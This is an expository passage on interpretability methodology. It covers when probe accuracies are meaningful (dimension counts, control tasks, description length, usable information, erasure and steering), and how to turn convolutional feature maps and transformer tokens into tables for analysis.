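Comparing the accuracies of linear and nonlinear probes only makes sense if those accuracies reflect what the network learned. A probe can score well for other reasons. For instance, it may have enough weights to fit any labels, or the property may be easy to read from the raw input. Simple checks catch most such cases, but even when a probe passes them, its accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information that the probe reads.

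### More dimensions than data

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many are enough. Suppose N points lie in d dimensions and each has a label of yes or no, which allows 2ᴺ labellings. Suppose also that the points are in general position, so that no line contains three of them, no plane within a larger space contains four, and so on. A flat boundary can then separate

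C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

of these labellings, where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n.

The proof adds one point at a time. If a boundary separates some labelling of the first N points, the new point falls on one side of it, so the labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Boundaries that must pass through a given point have one fewer degree of freedom, so this happens for C(N, d−1) labellings. So C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows. For the four corners of a square, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, all except XOR and its opposite.

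For N points in general position in d dimensions, the share of two-way labellings that a linear probe can separate equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N−1 fair coin tosses. This share is 1 when N is no larger than d + 1. The last feature maps of VGG-16 contain 25,088 numbers per image, so a linear probe can separate every two-way labelling of 10,000 images in general position, including random ones. Averaging each of the 512 channels over the image leaves 512 numbers, and the share falls below one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, because 9,999 tosses almost never give as few as 512 heads. In 512 dimensions, the share drops from about 79 per cent for 1,000 images to about 1 per cent for 1,100.

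The circle example has the same problem when the sample has only four points. At 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, the inputs form a square, and xy > 0 is one of the two labellings that no straight line can separate. The ReLU layer gives each input its own active unit, which makes all 16 possible labellings linearly separable. A linear probe that succeeds on these four points would therefore have succeeded with any labels. With 1,000 points, at most about 83 billion of the 10³⁰¹ possible labellings are linearly separable in four dimensions. A probe would almost certainly fail on random labels, so its success is much more informative.

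The main remedy is to test on new data, where a probe that has merely fitted random labels does no better than chance. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports probes on a vision model trained to recognise individual animals. Their AUC reached 1.00 on the training images, but on new animals the best values were 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. Testing on new animals, not just new photographs, matters because a model built to tell individuals apart makes it easy for a probe to memorise which ones are female, which would help it on other photographs of the same animals. Some of the probes had only 46 training images, one per animal. Any labelling of 46 points in general position is separable in 45 dimensions, so these probes' training accuracy was uninformative, but they still separated the sexes well in the middle and late layers.

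Researchers can also reduce the number of dimensions. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million features, and the weights of a single probe would take up gigabytes, so Alain and Bengio probed a fixed random subset of the features. Comparisons between networks are fairer when every probe has the same number of inputs, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reduces each image encoder's output to 64 dimensions before probing. Using PCA for this is risky because it can discard a property that lies along a direction with little variance. In the circle example, keeping only the two leading directions would discard the one that encodes whether xy > 0.

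### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A probe can do well on new data even if the network has learned nothing. In Alain and Bengio's MNIST test, a probe on random layers reached an error of 2 per cent, so 98 per cent accuracy on a trained network would not be evidence that training had helped. A random ReLU layer computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and some weighted sum of them may approximate the property being probed. With enough random units, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether xy > 0 for points on the circle. The natural baseline is therefore the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

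Probing the raw input as a baseline takes even less work. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that training a classifier can make the true variables behind its data linearly readable. They tested this on artificial images whose variables they knew. A linear readout of a shape's horizontal position from a trained convolutional network had a correlation of 0.99 with the true value, but a readout from the pixels alone already reached 0.92. For the angle of an object in another set of images, the correlation was 0.93 from the network and 0.04 from the pixels. The angle result is much better evidence that the network computed something, even though its score is lower.

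### Control tasks

A probe with many weights and a large training set may learn the task itself, using the activations only to identify the input. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on both a real task and a control task. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred, so a probe could learn the task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Keeping each word's tag fixed made it possible for a probe to beat chance on new sentences. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

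One experiment trained probes on almost 40,000 sentences to predict part-of-speech tags from ELMo, a language model from 2018. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, which gives a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3 and 92.8 per cent accurate, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 point on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 point. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, hardly improved selectivity on this task.

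The linear probe is sometimes less useful, though. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and the simplest probe 89.0 per cent. The MLP did even better on the control task, at 93.0 per cent. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the right choice here, because the simpler probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

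Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The table shows the part-of-speech results for ELMo's two layers and an untrained network given the same word vectors.

| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

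Probes on the second layer and on the untrained network have nearly the same accuracy. But the second layer has the highest selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the other two representations rely more on word identity, which is a strong clue to a word's part of speech. If so, the second layer must provide other information for its probe to reach the same accuracy.

The control score also depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from the layer, so it doesn't measure the probe alone. This affected a probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) that works by prompting the language model. It was 74.48 per cent accurate on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It is safer to conclude from high selectivity only that memorising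 words doesn't explain the probe's score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further and treats it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of holding a probe back. They take the aim of probing to be the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

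I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy can never be lower. Subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probabilities give the tightest bound. From this point of view, there is no difference between a probe's learning the task and the representation's containing the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal probe for one is a lookup table, so selecting for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

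According to one argument, a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and none about BERT. Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors in BERT, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much more information BERT gives than fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. Across eleven languages, the largest gain in predicting grammatical relations was 0.55 bits, in English. They describe this as at most 12 per cent more information, since the labels contain 4.48 bits. But fastText left only 1.00 bit unexplained, and BERT reduced that to 0.45, less than half.

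For parts of speech, the estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages. The true gain in mutual information cannot be negative, because one can recover the word itself from BERT's vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data. So even their best probes were measuring how easily a probe can extract the information, and they end by recommending that researchers define ease of extraction properly. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls in dispute, randomising the labels and randomising the representations, are equivalent.

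### Counting the effort

One way to define ease of extraction is to count the bits needed to communicate the labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, she can send a short message.

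In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its predictions to send the next block, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. Voita and Titov started with 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. The total is

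L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for the early blocks, and the message gets longer. In the circle example, a linear probe on the inputs gives each label a probability of about one half however many it has seen, so 1,000 labels cost about 1,000 bits. After the ReLU layer, a modest number of labels is enough to place the boundary, and the rest cost little.

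Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer MLP probe. Sending the labels without a probe would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

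On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The random tags had longer codes in all ten probe designs tested and higher accuracy in eight of them. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two layers also depended on the random seed.

A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 33 to 75 for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones. The two codes gave mostly consistent results, except for ELMo's second layer in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For an untrained network, the variational code was slightly shorter than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was clearly longer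 (65 against 55).

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the reader into the definition of information. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information about Y in X is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(y | x) that a predictor in V can approach, and H_V(Y) is the same for predictors that ignore X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is R² times the total variance of Y. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decryption creates usable information, which the data processing inequality forbids for the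 ordinary kind.

In the circle example, the inputs contain 0 bits of usable information about xy > 0 for linear classifiers, and the activations contain 1 bit. For quadratic classifiers, both contain 1 bit. This largely resolves the dispute over probe size, because usable information under the small V that Hewitt and Liang prefer is a different quantity from usable information under the largest V, which Pimentel and colleagues want. A probing result therefore has to be reported with the V used. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N samples. The bound typically shrinks as 1/√N and is looser for more flexible families.

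According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers still disagree about how large a probe should be. The paper uses a sensible compromise. It starts from an exact linear solution and adds MLPs of increasing width to it, so any improvement is over the best linear fit. Running the same series on shuffled targets then shows how much of that improvement a larger decoder could get without any structure in the data.

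### Rare and correlated properties

Suppose 1 per cent of texts have some property, and a probe catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. Its accuracy is about 95 per cent, which is worse than the 99 per cent from never flagging anything. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 92.5 per cent for this probe and 50 per cent for never flagging. Balanced accuracy better measures what the activations contain, but it does not show how the probe would perform in use, where it would flag 90 texts correctly and 495 wrongly out of every 10,000.

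Correlated properties are harder to handle, because a probe may detect something that tends to accompany the property instead of the property itself. Control labels can help if they preserve the suspected correlation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but breaks any other relationship between state and label. The real probes beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain their success, though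 another correlated property still might.

A correlation can also hold in the training data and fail elsewhere. Suppose someone collects points only from the upper half of the circle, where y is positive. Then xy > 0 exactly when x > 0, so a linear probe on the inputs is right every time on that half, including on new points, but wrong every time on the lower half. Othello-GPT had the same structure, since black is always "mine" on odd turns. Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal this failure, so detecting it requires a test set in which the correlation is absent or reversed.

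### Tests of statistical significance

In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues found only two studies that test it as a statistical hypothesis. In one, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in which people had marked attributes such as an object's size or position. They trained linear classifiers on the second-to-last layers of two image networks, balanced the classes by resampling, and repeated this ten times. They tested whether accuracy was above 50 per cent. Because they ran 85 tests, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 85 to limit false positives. Most attributes passed, but some of those, such as whether a picture was unusually dark or bright, could also be read from untrained networks or raw pixels.

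Chance is a very low standard of comparison, since with 10,000 test images an accuracy of 51 per cent is already two standard errors above it. The ten repetitions also used the same images, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. Comparing each trained network with its untrained copy would have been more informative. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* repeats the experiment on 43,603 images with other encoders, and includes controls with random weights and raw pixels. MLP probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than linear ones, so for these attributes a moderately flexible probe recovers little more than a linear one.

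Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether features combine by addition. They took 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as "location" or "genre", averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts, and fitted one vector per concept. They added these concept vectors to predict the average vector for a combination left out of the fit, then repeated the procedure on 100 random shuffles of the labels. For the sentence model SBERT, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.78 with the real labels and 0.49 with shuffled ones. The correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59 per cent of the time with the real labels and 4 per cent with shuffled ones.

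Shuffling the labels was essential for interpreting the cosine similarity. In an untrained BERT the similarity was 0.9884, higher than at any later stage of training, but shuffled labels gave 0.9882 because all the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so any prediction scored well. Guo and colleagues conclude that the untrained vectors lack conceptual structure. However, their other measure suggests that some additive structure was there from the start, perhaps because sentences about the same concepts share words. The untrained network put the right combination among the five nearest 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing, and the figure was still 44 per cent after a million training steps.

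A statistically significant result can also be small. When Guo and colleagues split words into roots and suffixes, the prediction error for a set of older word vectors was 39.85, while the lowest error among the shuffled versions was 43.91. Lee and colleagues raise a more basic limitation. These tests can reject the idea that labels and vectors are unrelated, but they can't establish that the representation is linear, and it is hard to say what activations would look like if it were nonlinear.

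### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe is an addition to the network, and later layers may ignore the direction that it reads. Suppose the next layer of the circle example computes only h₁ − h₂, which equals u. A linear probe still reads xy > 0 from the activations perfectly, although the output depends only on u. To test for this, a researcher can erase the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, erasing it replaces h with

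h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Here w = (½, ½, −½, −½). At 30 degrees, removing the component along w changes the activations from (0.97, 0, 0.26, 0) to about (0.79, −0.18, 0.44, 0.18). The sum h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is now zero for this and every other input, and a newly trained linear probe does no better than chance. But h₁ − h₂ is still 0.97, so the output is unchanged and the network was not using the direction. If the next layer had computed h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, its output would now be zero for every input.

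The example also shows two ways erasure can mislead. The erased activations still determine u and v, so a nonlinear later layer could recover xy > 0 without the direction. Erasure also changed two of the four units from zero to nonzero values, one of them negative, which a ReLU layer can never produce. Such unnatural activations might damage a large network's output for reasons unrelated to the property. A useful comparison is to erase a random direction and change the activations by the same amount. If that does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence about the property.

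Changing activations along a probe's direction tests a more specific prediction than erasing the direction, because the output should change in a particular way if the model uses that direction. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc this way in Othello-GPT, the model's top moves largely fitted the altered board. Probes also worked on the one-layer Othello model, which did not use the board to choose its moves, so probe accuracy alone could not distinguish the two cases.

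Adding a direction to a model's activations doesn't always change its behaviour as intended, even for properties that the model seems to represent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. In earlier tests, such vectors had worked on average for many behaviours, but they had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Steering could also fail when the prompts changed.

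Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Both can be measured before any steering. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so none of them should be treated as the direction of the behaviour. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. However, the evidence is a correlation across data sets, and poorly chosen examples could also make the differences point in different directions.

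The circle illustrates Braun's explanation. In the inputs, the points with xy > 0 and those without have the same average, (0, 0), so the steering vector, which is the difference between the averages, is zero. After the ReLU layer, it is about (0.26, 0.26, −0.26, −0.26). Adding it raises h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ by 1.05. The lowest value of that sum is −1, so the vector turns every "no" into a "yes". For concepts that lie along a curve, steering may have to follow the curve. Successful steering is also limited evidence, since Shukla's steering vectors almost never contained the concept they were meant to produce.

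### Reporting a probe result

A reader can judge a probe result if the report covers the following points.

1. Name the model, the layer, the token position or pooling, the data and the exact labels. State beforehand what accuracy would count as success.
2. Give the number of training examples next to the number of dimensions, and describe the probe, including any penalty on its weights. Keep all examples of the same word, animal or document on one side of the split between training and test data.
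3. Report how common each class is, with balanced accuracy or AUC.
4. Run the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network.
5. Add control labels that preserve the most likely shortcut, such as word identity or position.
6. If the claim is that a property is easy to extract, show how accuracy grows with the number of training examples, or give a description length. If it is that the property is stored nonlinearly, compare the nonlinear probe with a well-fitted linear one.
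7. Test on data from another source, chosen so that known correlations no longer hold.
8. Claim that the network uses the property only after changing or erasing the direction, and report what a random change of the same size does.

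## Convolutional feature maps and token sequences

All the measurements described so far start from a table with one row per sample and one column per unit. A convolutional layer instead produces a block of height × width × channels for each image, because it applies the same small filters at every position and the outputs of each filter form a grid, the feature map of one channel. To build the table, the researcher has to decide what counts as a sample and what counts as a dimension.

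The last pooling layer of the image classifier VGG-16 has 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels. There are three common ways to turn its output for 50 images into a table.

| Treatment | One row is | Rows | Columns | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | an image | 50 | 25,088 | 50 |
| Positions as samples | a position in an image | 2,450 | 512 | 512 |
| Averaging over positions | an image | 50 | 512 | 50 |

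The first two tables contain the same 1,254,400 numbers in different arrangements. Averaging leaves only 25,600.

### What each treatment discards

Flattening keeps every number, but most measurements on the flattened table ignore which positions are next to each other. Scrambling the 49 positions in the same way for every image would not change the rank, the distances between images or the best linear probe's accuracy. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, showed this with stacks of handwritten digits, measuring how far apart two representations remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. With flattened maps, this measure did not distinguish scrambled digits from intact ones, but it did when only the channels could be rotated.

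Treating positions as samples discards which image each row came from and where in the image it was. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, argue for this treatment because a filter receives a long series of small patches rather than a whole image. With positions as samples, they measured nonlinearity as the entropy of a layer's ReLU masks, which is the average number of bits needed to specify which channels are active. In the circle example, the entropy is 2 bits because the four masks are equally common, and it is zero for the inputs between 50° and 130° because they all share one mask. Since C channels allow 2ᶜ masks, counting them was impractical, so Janik and Witaszczyk estimated the entropy with a trained classifier. Flattening would have made this much harder, because each mask in the VGG-16 layer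 would have covered 25,088 units instead of 512.

Averaging over positions discards location and all variation within an image. *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (2019) averages feature maps before applying PCA, and states the assumption that each channel stands for one feature and that all features are evenly active over the image. Averaging can hide a feature that isn't evenly active. Suppose a feature map has 49 positions with independent noise. If a feature is active everywhere, averaging leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by 7. If the feature is active at only one position, averaging divides the signal by 49 and the noise by 7, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to one seventh of its value at that position.

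The treatments also give different results when an object moves. Suppose an object activates one channel at one position, with strength 1, and appears in a different place in each of 49 images. The flattened rows are then 49 perpendicular vectors, all √2 apart, and form a matrix of rank 49. Two pictures of this object are as far apart as pictures of two different objects. After averaging, all 49 rows are identical. With positions as samples, every row is either zero or the same vector, so the rank is 1. Real feature maps are less clear-cut, because activity usually spreads over several positions and objects can move by less than the spacing between positions.

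The 2,450 rows are not 2,450 independent samples. Each position in VGG-16's last pooling layer responds to a region of the image 212 pixels wide, and neighbouring regions are only 32 pixels apart, so they overlap by 85 per cent. If activations at any two positions in the same image have a correlation of ρ, an average over all the rows is about as uncertain as an average over

2,450 / (1 + 48ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.2, that is about 231. Error bars based on 2,450 would be less than a third of the right width.

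### Two positions on the circle

A small extension of the circle example shows how the choice affects the results. Suppose each image has a left and a right position, each holding a point on the circle with an independent angle, and the four-unit layer is applied at both.

| Treatment | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio, inputs | Participation ratio, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
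| Positions as samples | 1 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Averaging | 2 | 2 | 2.65 |

Two angles determine each flattened image, so the ID is 2. Treating positions as samples gives the same results as the original circle. Averaging is the most misleading option because it hides the curve that the activations at each position lie on. The midpoints between pairs of points on a circle fill a disc, so the averaged inputs form a flat cloud whose ID and linear dimension agree.

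Suppose we want to know whether x and y have the same sign at the left position. A linear probe on the flattened activations is always right, because it can give zero weight to all but the left position's four units. No probe on the averages, linear or not, can be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Swapping left and right doesn't change the averages, so a probe on them is equally accurate for either side. In half of the images the two sides differ in this property, so any answer is right for exactly one of them. The linear probe that checks whether the average of h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive reaches the 75 per cent limit.

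### Factorisation

Collins and colleagues treated each position as a sample when they compressed activations with NMF. Flattening each image's activations into one sample would have made their curves much less informative, because with 50 images, NMF is exact at k = 50 for any layer, since each image can serve as its own profile.

The choice also changes what a profile means. In a flattened table, a profile is a pattern of activity at fixed positions across the whole image, whereas with positions as samples, it is a pattern across channels that can occur anywhere. Collins and colleagues mention earlier work in which NMF profiles of an image classifier corresponded to meaningful parts of the pictures, so the number of profiles needed for a batch may depend partly on how many kinds of things its images contain.

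This complicates the argument that connects non-negative rank with linearity. A single image always passes the ReLU-mask test when it counts as one sample, but with positions as samples it becomes a batch, which can fail. The two treatments can also give different results for several images. If a channel is active in the left half of every image and inactive in the right half, the flattened images all have the same mask and the layer is exactly affine on them, but the masks differ when positions are the samples. Collins and colleagues expected similar inputs to have similar masks, which is more plausible for whole images of one class than for their positions, since the positions cover background as well as the object.

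Treating positions as samples makes the projection matrix in PCA much smaller. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) projects the output of each convolutional layer onto its main directions with a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same projection of the channels at every position. For a layer with 512 channels, the projection matrix is 512 × 512, while projecting the flattened maps could require a 25,088 × 25,088 matrix. In tests on 26 trained VGG13 networks, keeping 99.6 per cent of the variance in every layer made no detectable difference to performance, and random subspaces of the same size preserved performance less well.

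### Intrinsic dimension

Ansuini and colleagues used flattened maps. This is practical because TwoNN takes a few seconds on a desktop computer for about 10,000 points with 100,000 coordinates each. The estimated dimension includes variation in object position, so an object that can move freely across the image in both directions adds up to two dimensions.

One of their data sets contained 1,440 images of 40 computer-generated objects, each shown in 36 views chosen to vary in rotation, size and horizontal position. In a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on these images, the fourth pooling layer, which has 100,352 units, had an ID of about 19. The ID then fell towards the output. Part of that fall could come from the network becoming less sensitive to position, and comparing the ID of flattened and averaged maps at each layer would help show how much.

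Whether positions are averaged or flattened may also explain part of an apparent difference between architectures. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over positions in Image GPT and found a peak ID of about 25 in its smallest version, far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found in convolutional networks. Valeriani and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their vectors had 512 numbers, while the convolutional ones had between about 10,000 and a million. But the convolutional vectors were that long because they were flattened maps, so a fair comparison would use the same method for both.

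Using every position as a sample is a poor choice for TwoNN. Activations often change gradually across an image, so the nearest neighbours of a position in activation space may be the adjacent positions in the same image. TwoNN then measures the spacing of the grid. For example, if points lie at equal intervals along a straight line, each interior point has two neighbours at exactly the same distance, so its ln μ is zero and the estimate goes to infinity as the line gets longer, although the ID is 1. Taking one position from each of many images avoids this problem. Janik and Witaszczyk did this in an appendix, where they studied particular positions separately.

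### Affine fits

A convolutional layer applies the same computation to every patch, so the natural affine fit also uses one map for all positions. Each row of the input table should contain the whole patch that a filter covers. For a 3 × 3 filter over 512 channels, that is 4,608 numbers. Fifty images with 7 × 7 positions provide only 2,450 patches, so the map would fit them perfectly whatever the layer did. Flattening each feature map into a single vector makes this problem far worse. An affine map between two flattened layers of 14 × 14 × 512 has about ten billion weights and can fit almost any set of up to 100,000 images perfectly.

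If the same affine map acts at every position, the average output is that map applied to the average input, so R² is still 1 after averaging. But a nonlinear function can also look almost affine after averaging. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU have a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a tenth of their variance between images and the rest within them. The best affine fit has an R² of 0.73 for individual positions and 0.97 for averages over thousands of positions. R² is higher for the averages because the average output depends smoothly on the average input, and the average inputs vary so little between images that they cover only a short, nearly straight part of the curve.

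Bouniot and colleagues averaged over positions before computing their affinity score because they considered the flattened maps too large. They report that flattening, averaging and summing all gave the same score. This cannot hold for all data, since averaging would raise the score in the ReLU example from 0.62 to about 0.88. If all positions were independent, the score would approach 1 as the number of positions grew, because averages of many independent values are close to Gaussian and the score's affine map can turn any Gaussian distribution into any other. Real feature maps are less extreme, since many published scores are well below 1, but anyone applying the score to a new network should still repeat the comparison on a few layers.

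### Probes

A linear probe on averaged maps can never fit its training data better than one on flattened maps. If h(p, c) is the activation of channel c at position p, and there are P positions, the score of the averaged probe is

Σ w(c) × [average of h(p, c) over p] + b = Σ Σ (w(c)/P) × h(p, c) + b.

The right-hand side is a probe on the flattened maps that uses the same weights at every position. A probe trained on the flattened maps can use these weights or any others, so its best training loss is at least as low as the averaged probe's. This argument doesn't apply to max pooling, which keeps each channel's largest value, because taking a maximum is not linear. On new images, the averaged probe may well do better, since it has 512 weights per class instead of 25,088. By Cover's theorem, both probes can fit almost any labels with 50 training images.

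Alain and Bengio averaged the feature maps of ResNet-50 over positions, which reduced 784 positions to one in each of the first seven blocks but only 49 to one in each of the last three. Averaging therefore discarded more detail in the early blocks, which may exaggerate how much the features improve with depth. This difference can't explain improvement between blocks whose feature maps are the same size. Averaging is easy to justify in the last block, because ResNets also average over positions before the final classifier. In VGG-16, by contrast, the layer after the last feature maps takes all 25,088 of their values as input, so it can use information about location that averaging removes.

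Alain and Bengio used random subsets of 1,000 features each for Inception v3. Using a random subset keeps some information about location without assuming that features are spread evenly. But it treats layers unequally, since one layer may keep 1,000 of 4,000 features and another 1,000 of 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that there was no simple fair solution, though 13 of the 17 layers they probed had more than 100,000 features. They also considered learning a projection to fewer dimensions, but the projection matrix could need more storage than the probe.

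Averaging can also make a linear readout slower to train. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares flattening and averaging mathematically for very wide networks. Flattening compares two images only at matching positions, while averaging compares every position in one image with every position in the other. Averaging multiplied the condition number, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of learning, by roughly the number of positions, which would be 49 for a 7 × 7 map. If this carries over to probes on trained networks, a probe on averaged maps could look worse than it is because training stopped too early.

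### The Fourier transform

Flattening takes a lot of computation and memory when a method needs the covariance of all units. VGG-16's last pooling layer has 25,088 units, and their covariance matrix has about 629 million entries. Raghu and colleagues had this problem when comparing layers with canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of units in one layer that correlate with combinations in another. When they compared the same layer in two networks, they treated positions as samples, since each position covers the same image patch in both. Positions in different layers don't correspond this way, so Raghu and colleagues flattened the maps for those comparisons.

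They reduced the computation with a Fourier transform, which rewrites each feature map as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. If the data include every shifted copy of each image, and all earlier layers are convolution or pooling layers whose edges wrap around, the covariance between two units depends only on their channels and the displacement between their positions. Waves of different frequencies are then uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix splits into 49 separate blocks of 512 × 512, with about 12.8 million entries in total. The transform only rotates the data, so it doesn't change the correlations the method finds.

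The block structure also raises the limit on rank. With 50 images, each block can have rank up to 50, so the whole matrix can have rank up to 2,450. The extra rank comes from assuming that shifted copies are equally likely, which is questionable for photographs with the sky at the top and the subject in the middle. Many networks also pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around. Still, for a channel of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, Raghu and colleagues found that the transformed covariance was approximately diagonal even without shifted copies. The transform doesn't help with TwoNN, since a rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

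Williams and colleagues avoided most of the computation by allowing rotations among channels only. At first they also allowed one network's maps to shift as a whole relative to the other's, but they dropped this step because the best shift was usually close to zero. For a 7 × 7 map, the most demanding part of the calculation would take about 118,000 times as many operations with flattened maps as with the channel-only version. Flattening also needed more data. On CIFAR-10, the flattened distance between two networks was still rising at 10,000 images, the size of the entire test set, while the channel-only distance approached its final value sooner. A flattened distance computed from a few hundred images may therefore depend more on the sample size than on the networks.

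### Tokens in a transformer

The same question arises for transformers, which produce a table for each text with one row per token and one column per hidden dimension. Tokens correspond to positions, and hidden dimensions to channels. Flattening the table is rarely possible because texts differ in length. Most studies use the last token's vector, average the vectors over tokens, or treat every token as a separate sample.

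In models that read from left to right, only the last token can draw on all the others. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023) estimates ID at the last token for this reason, and because the model predicts the next token from it. The paper does not test averaging over tokens. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also estimates ID at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer the question.

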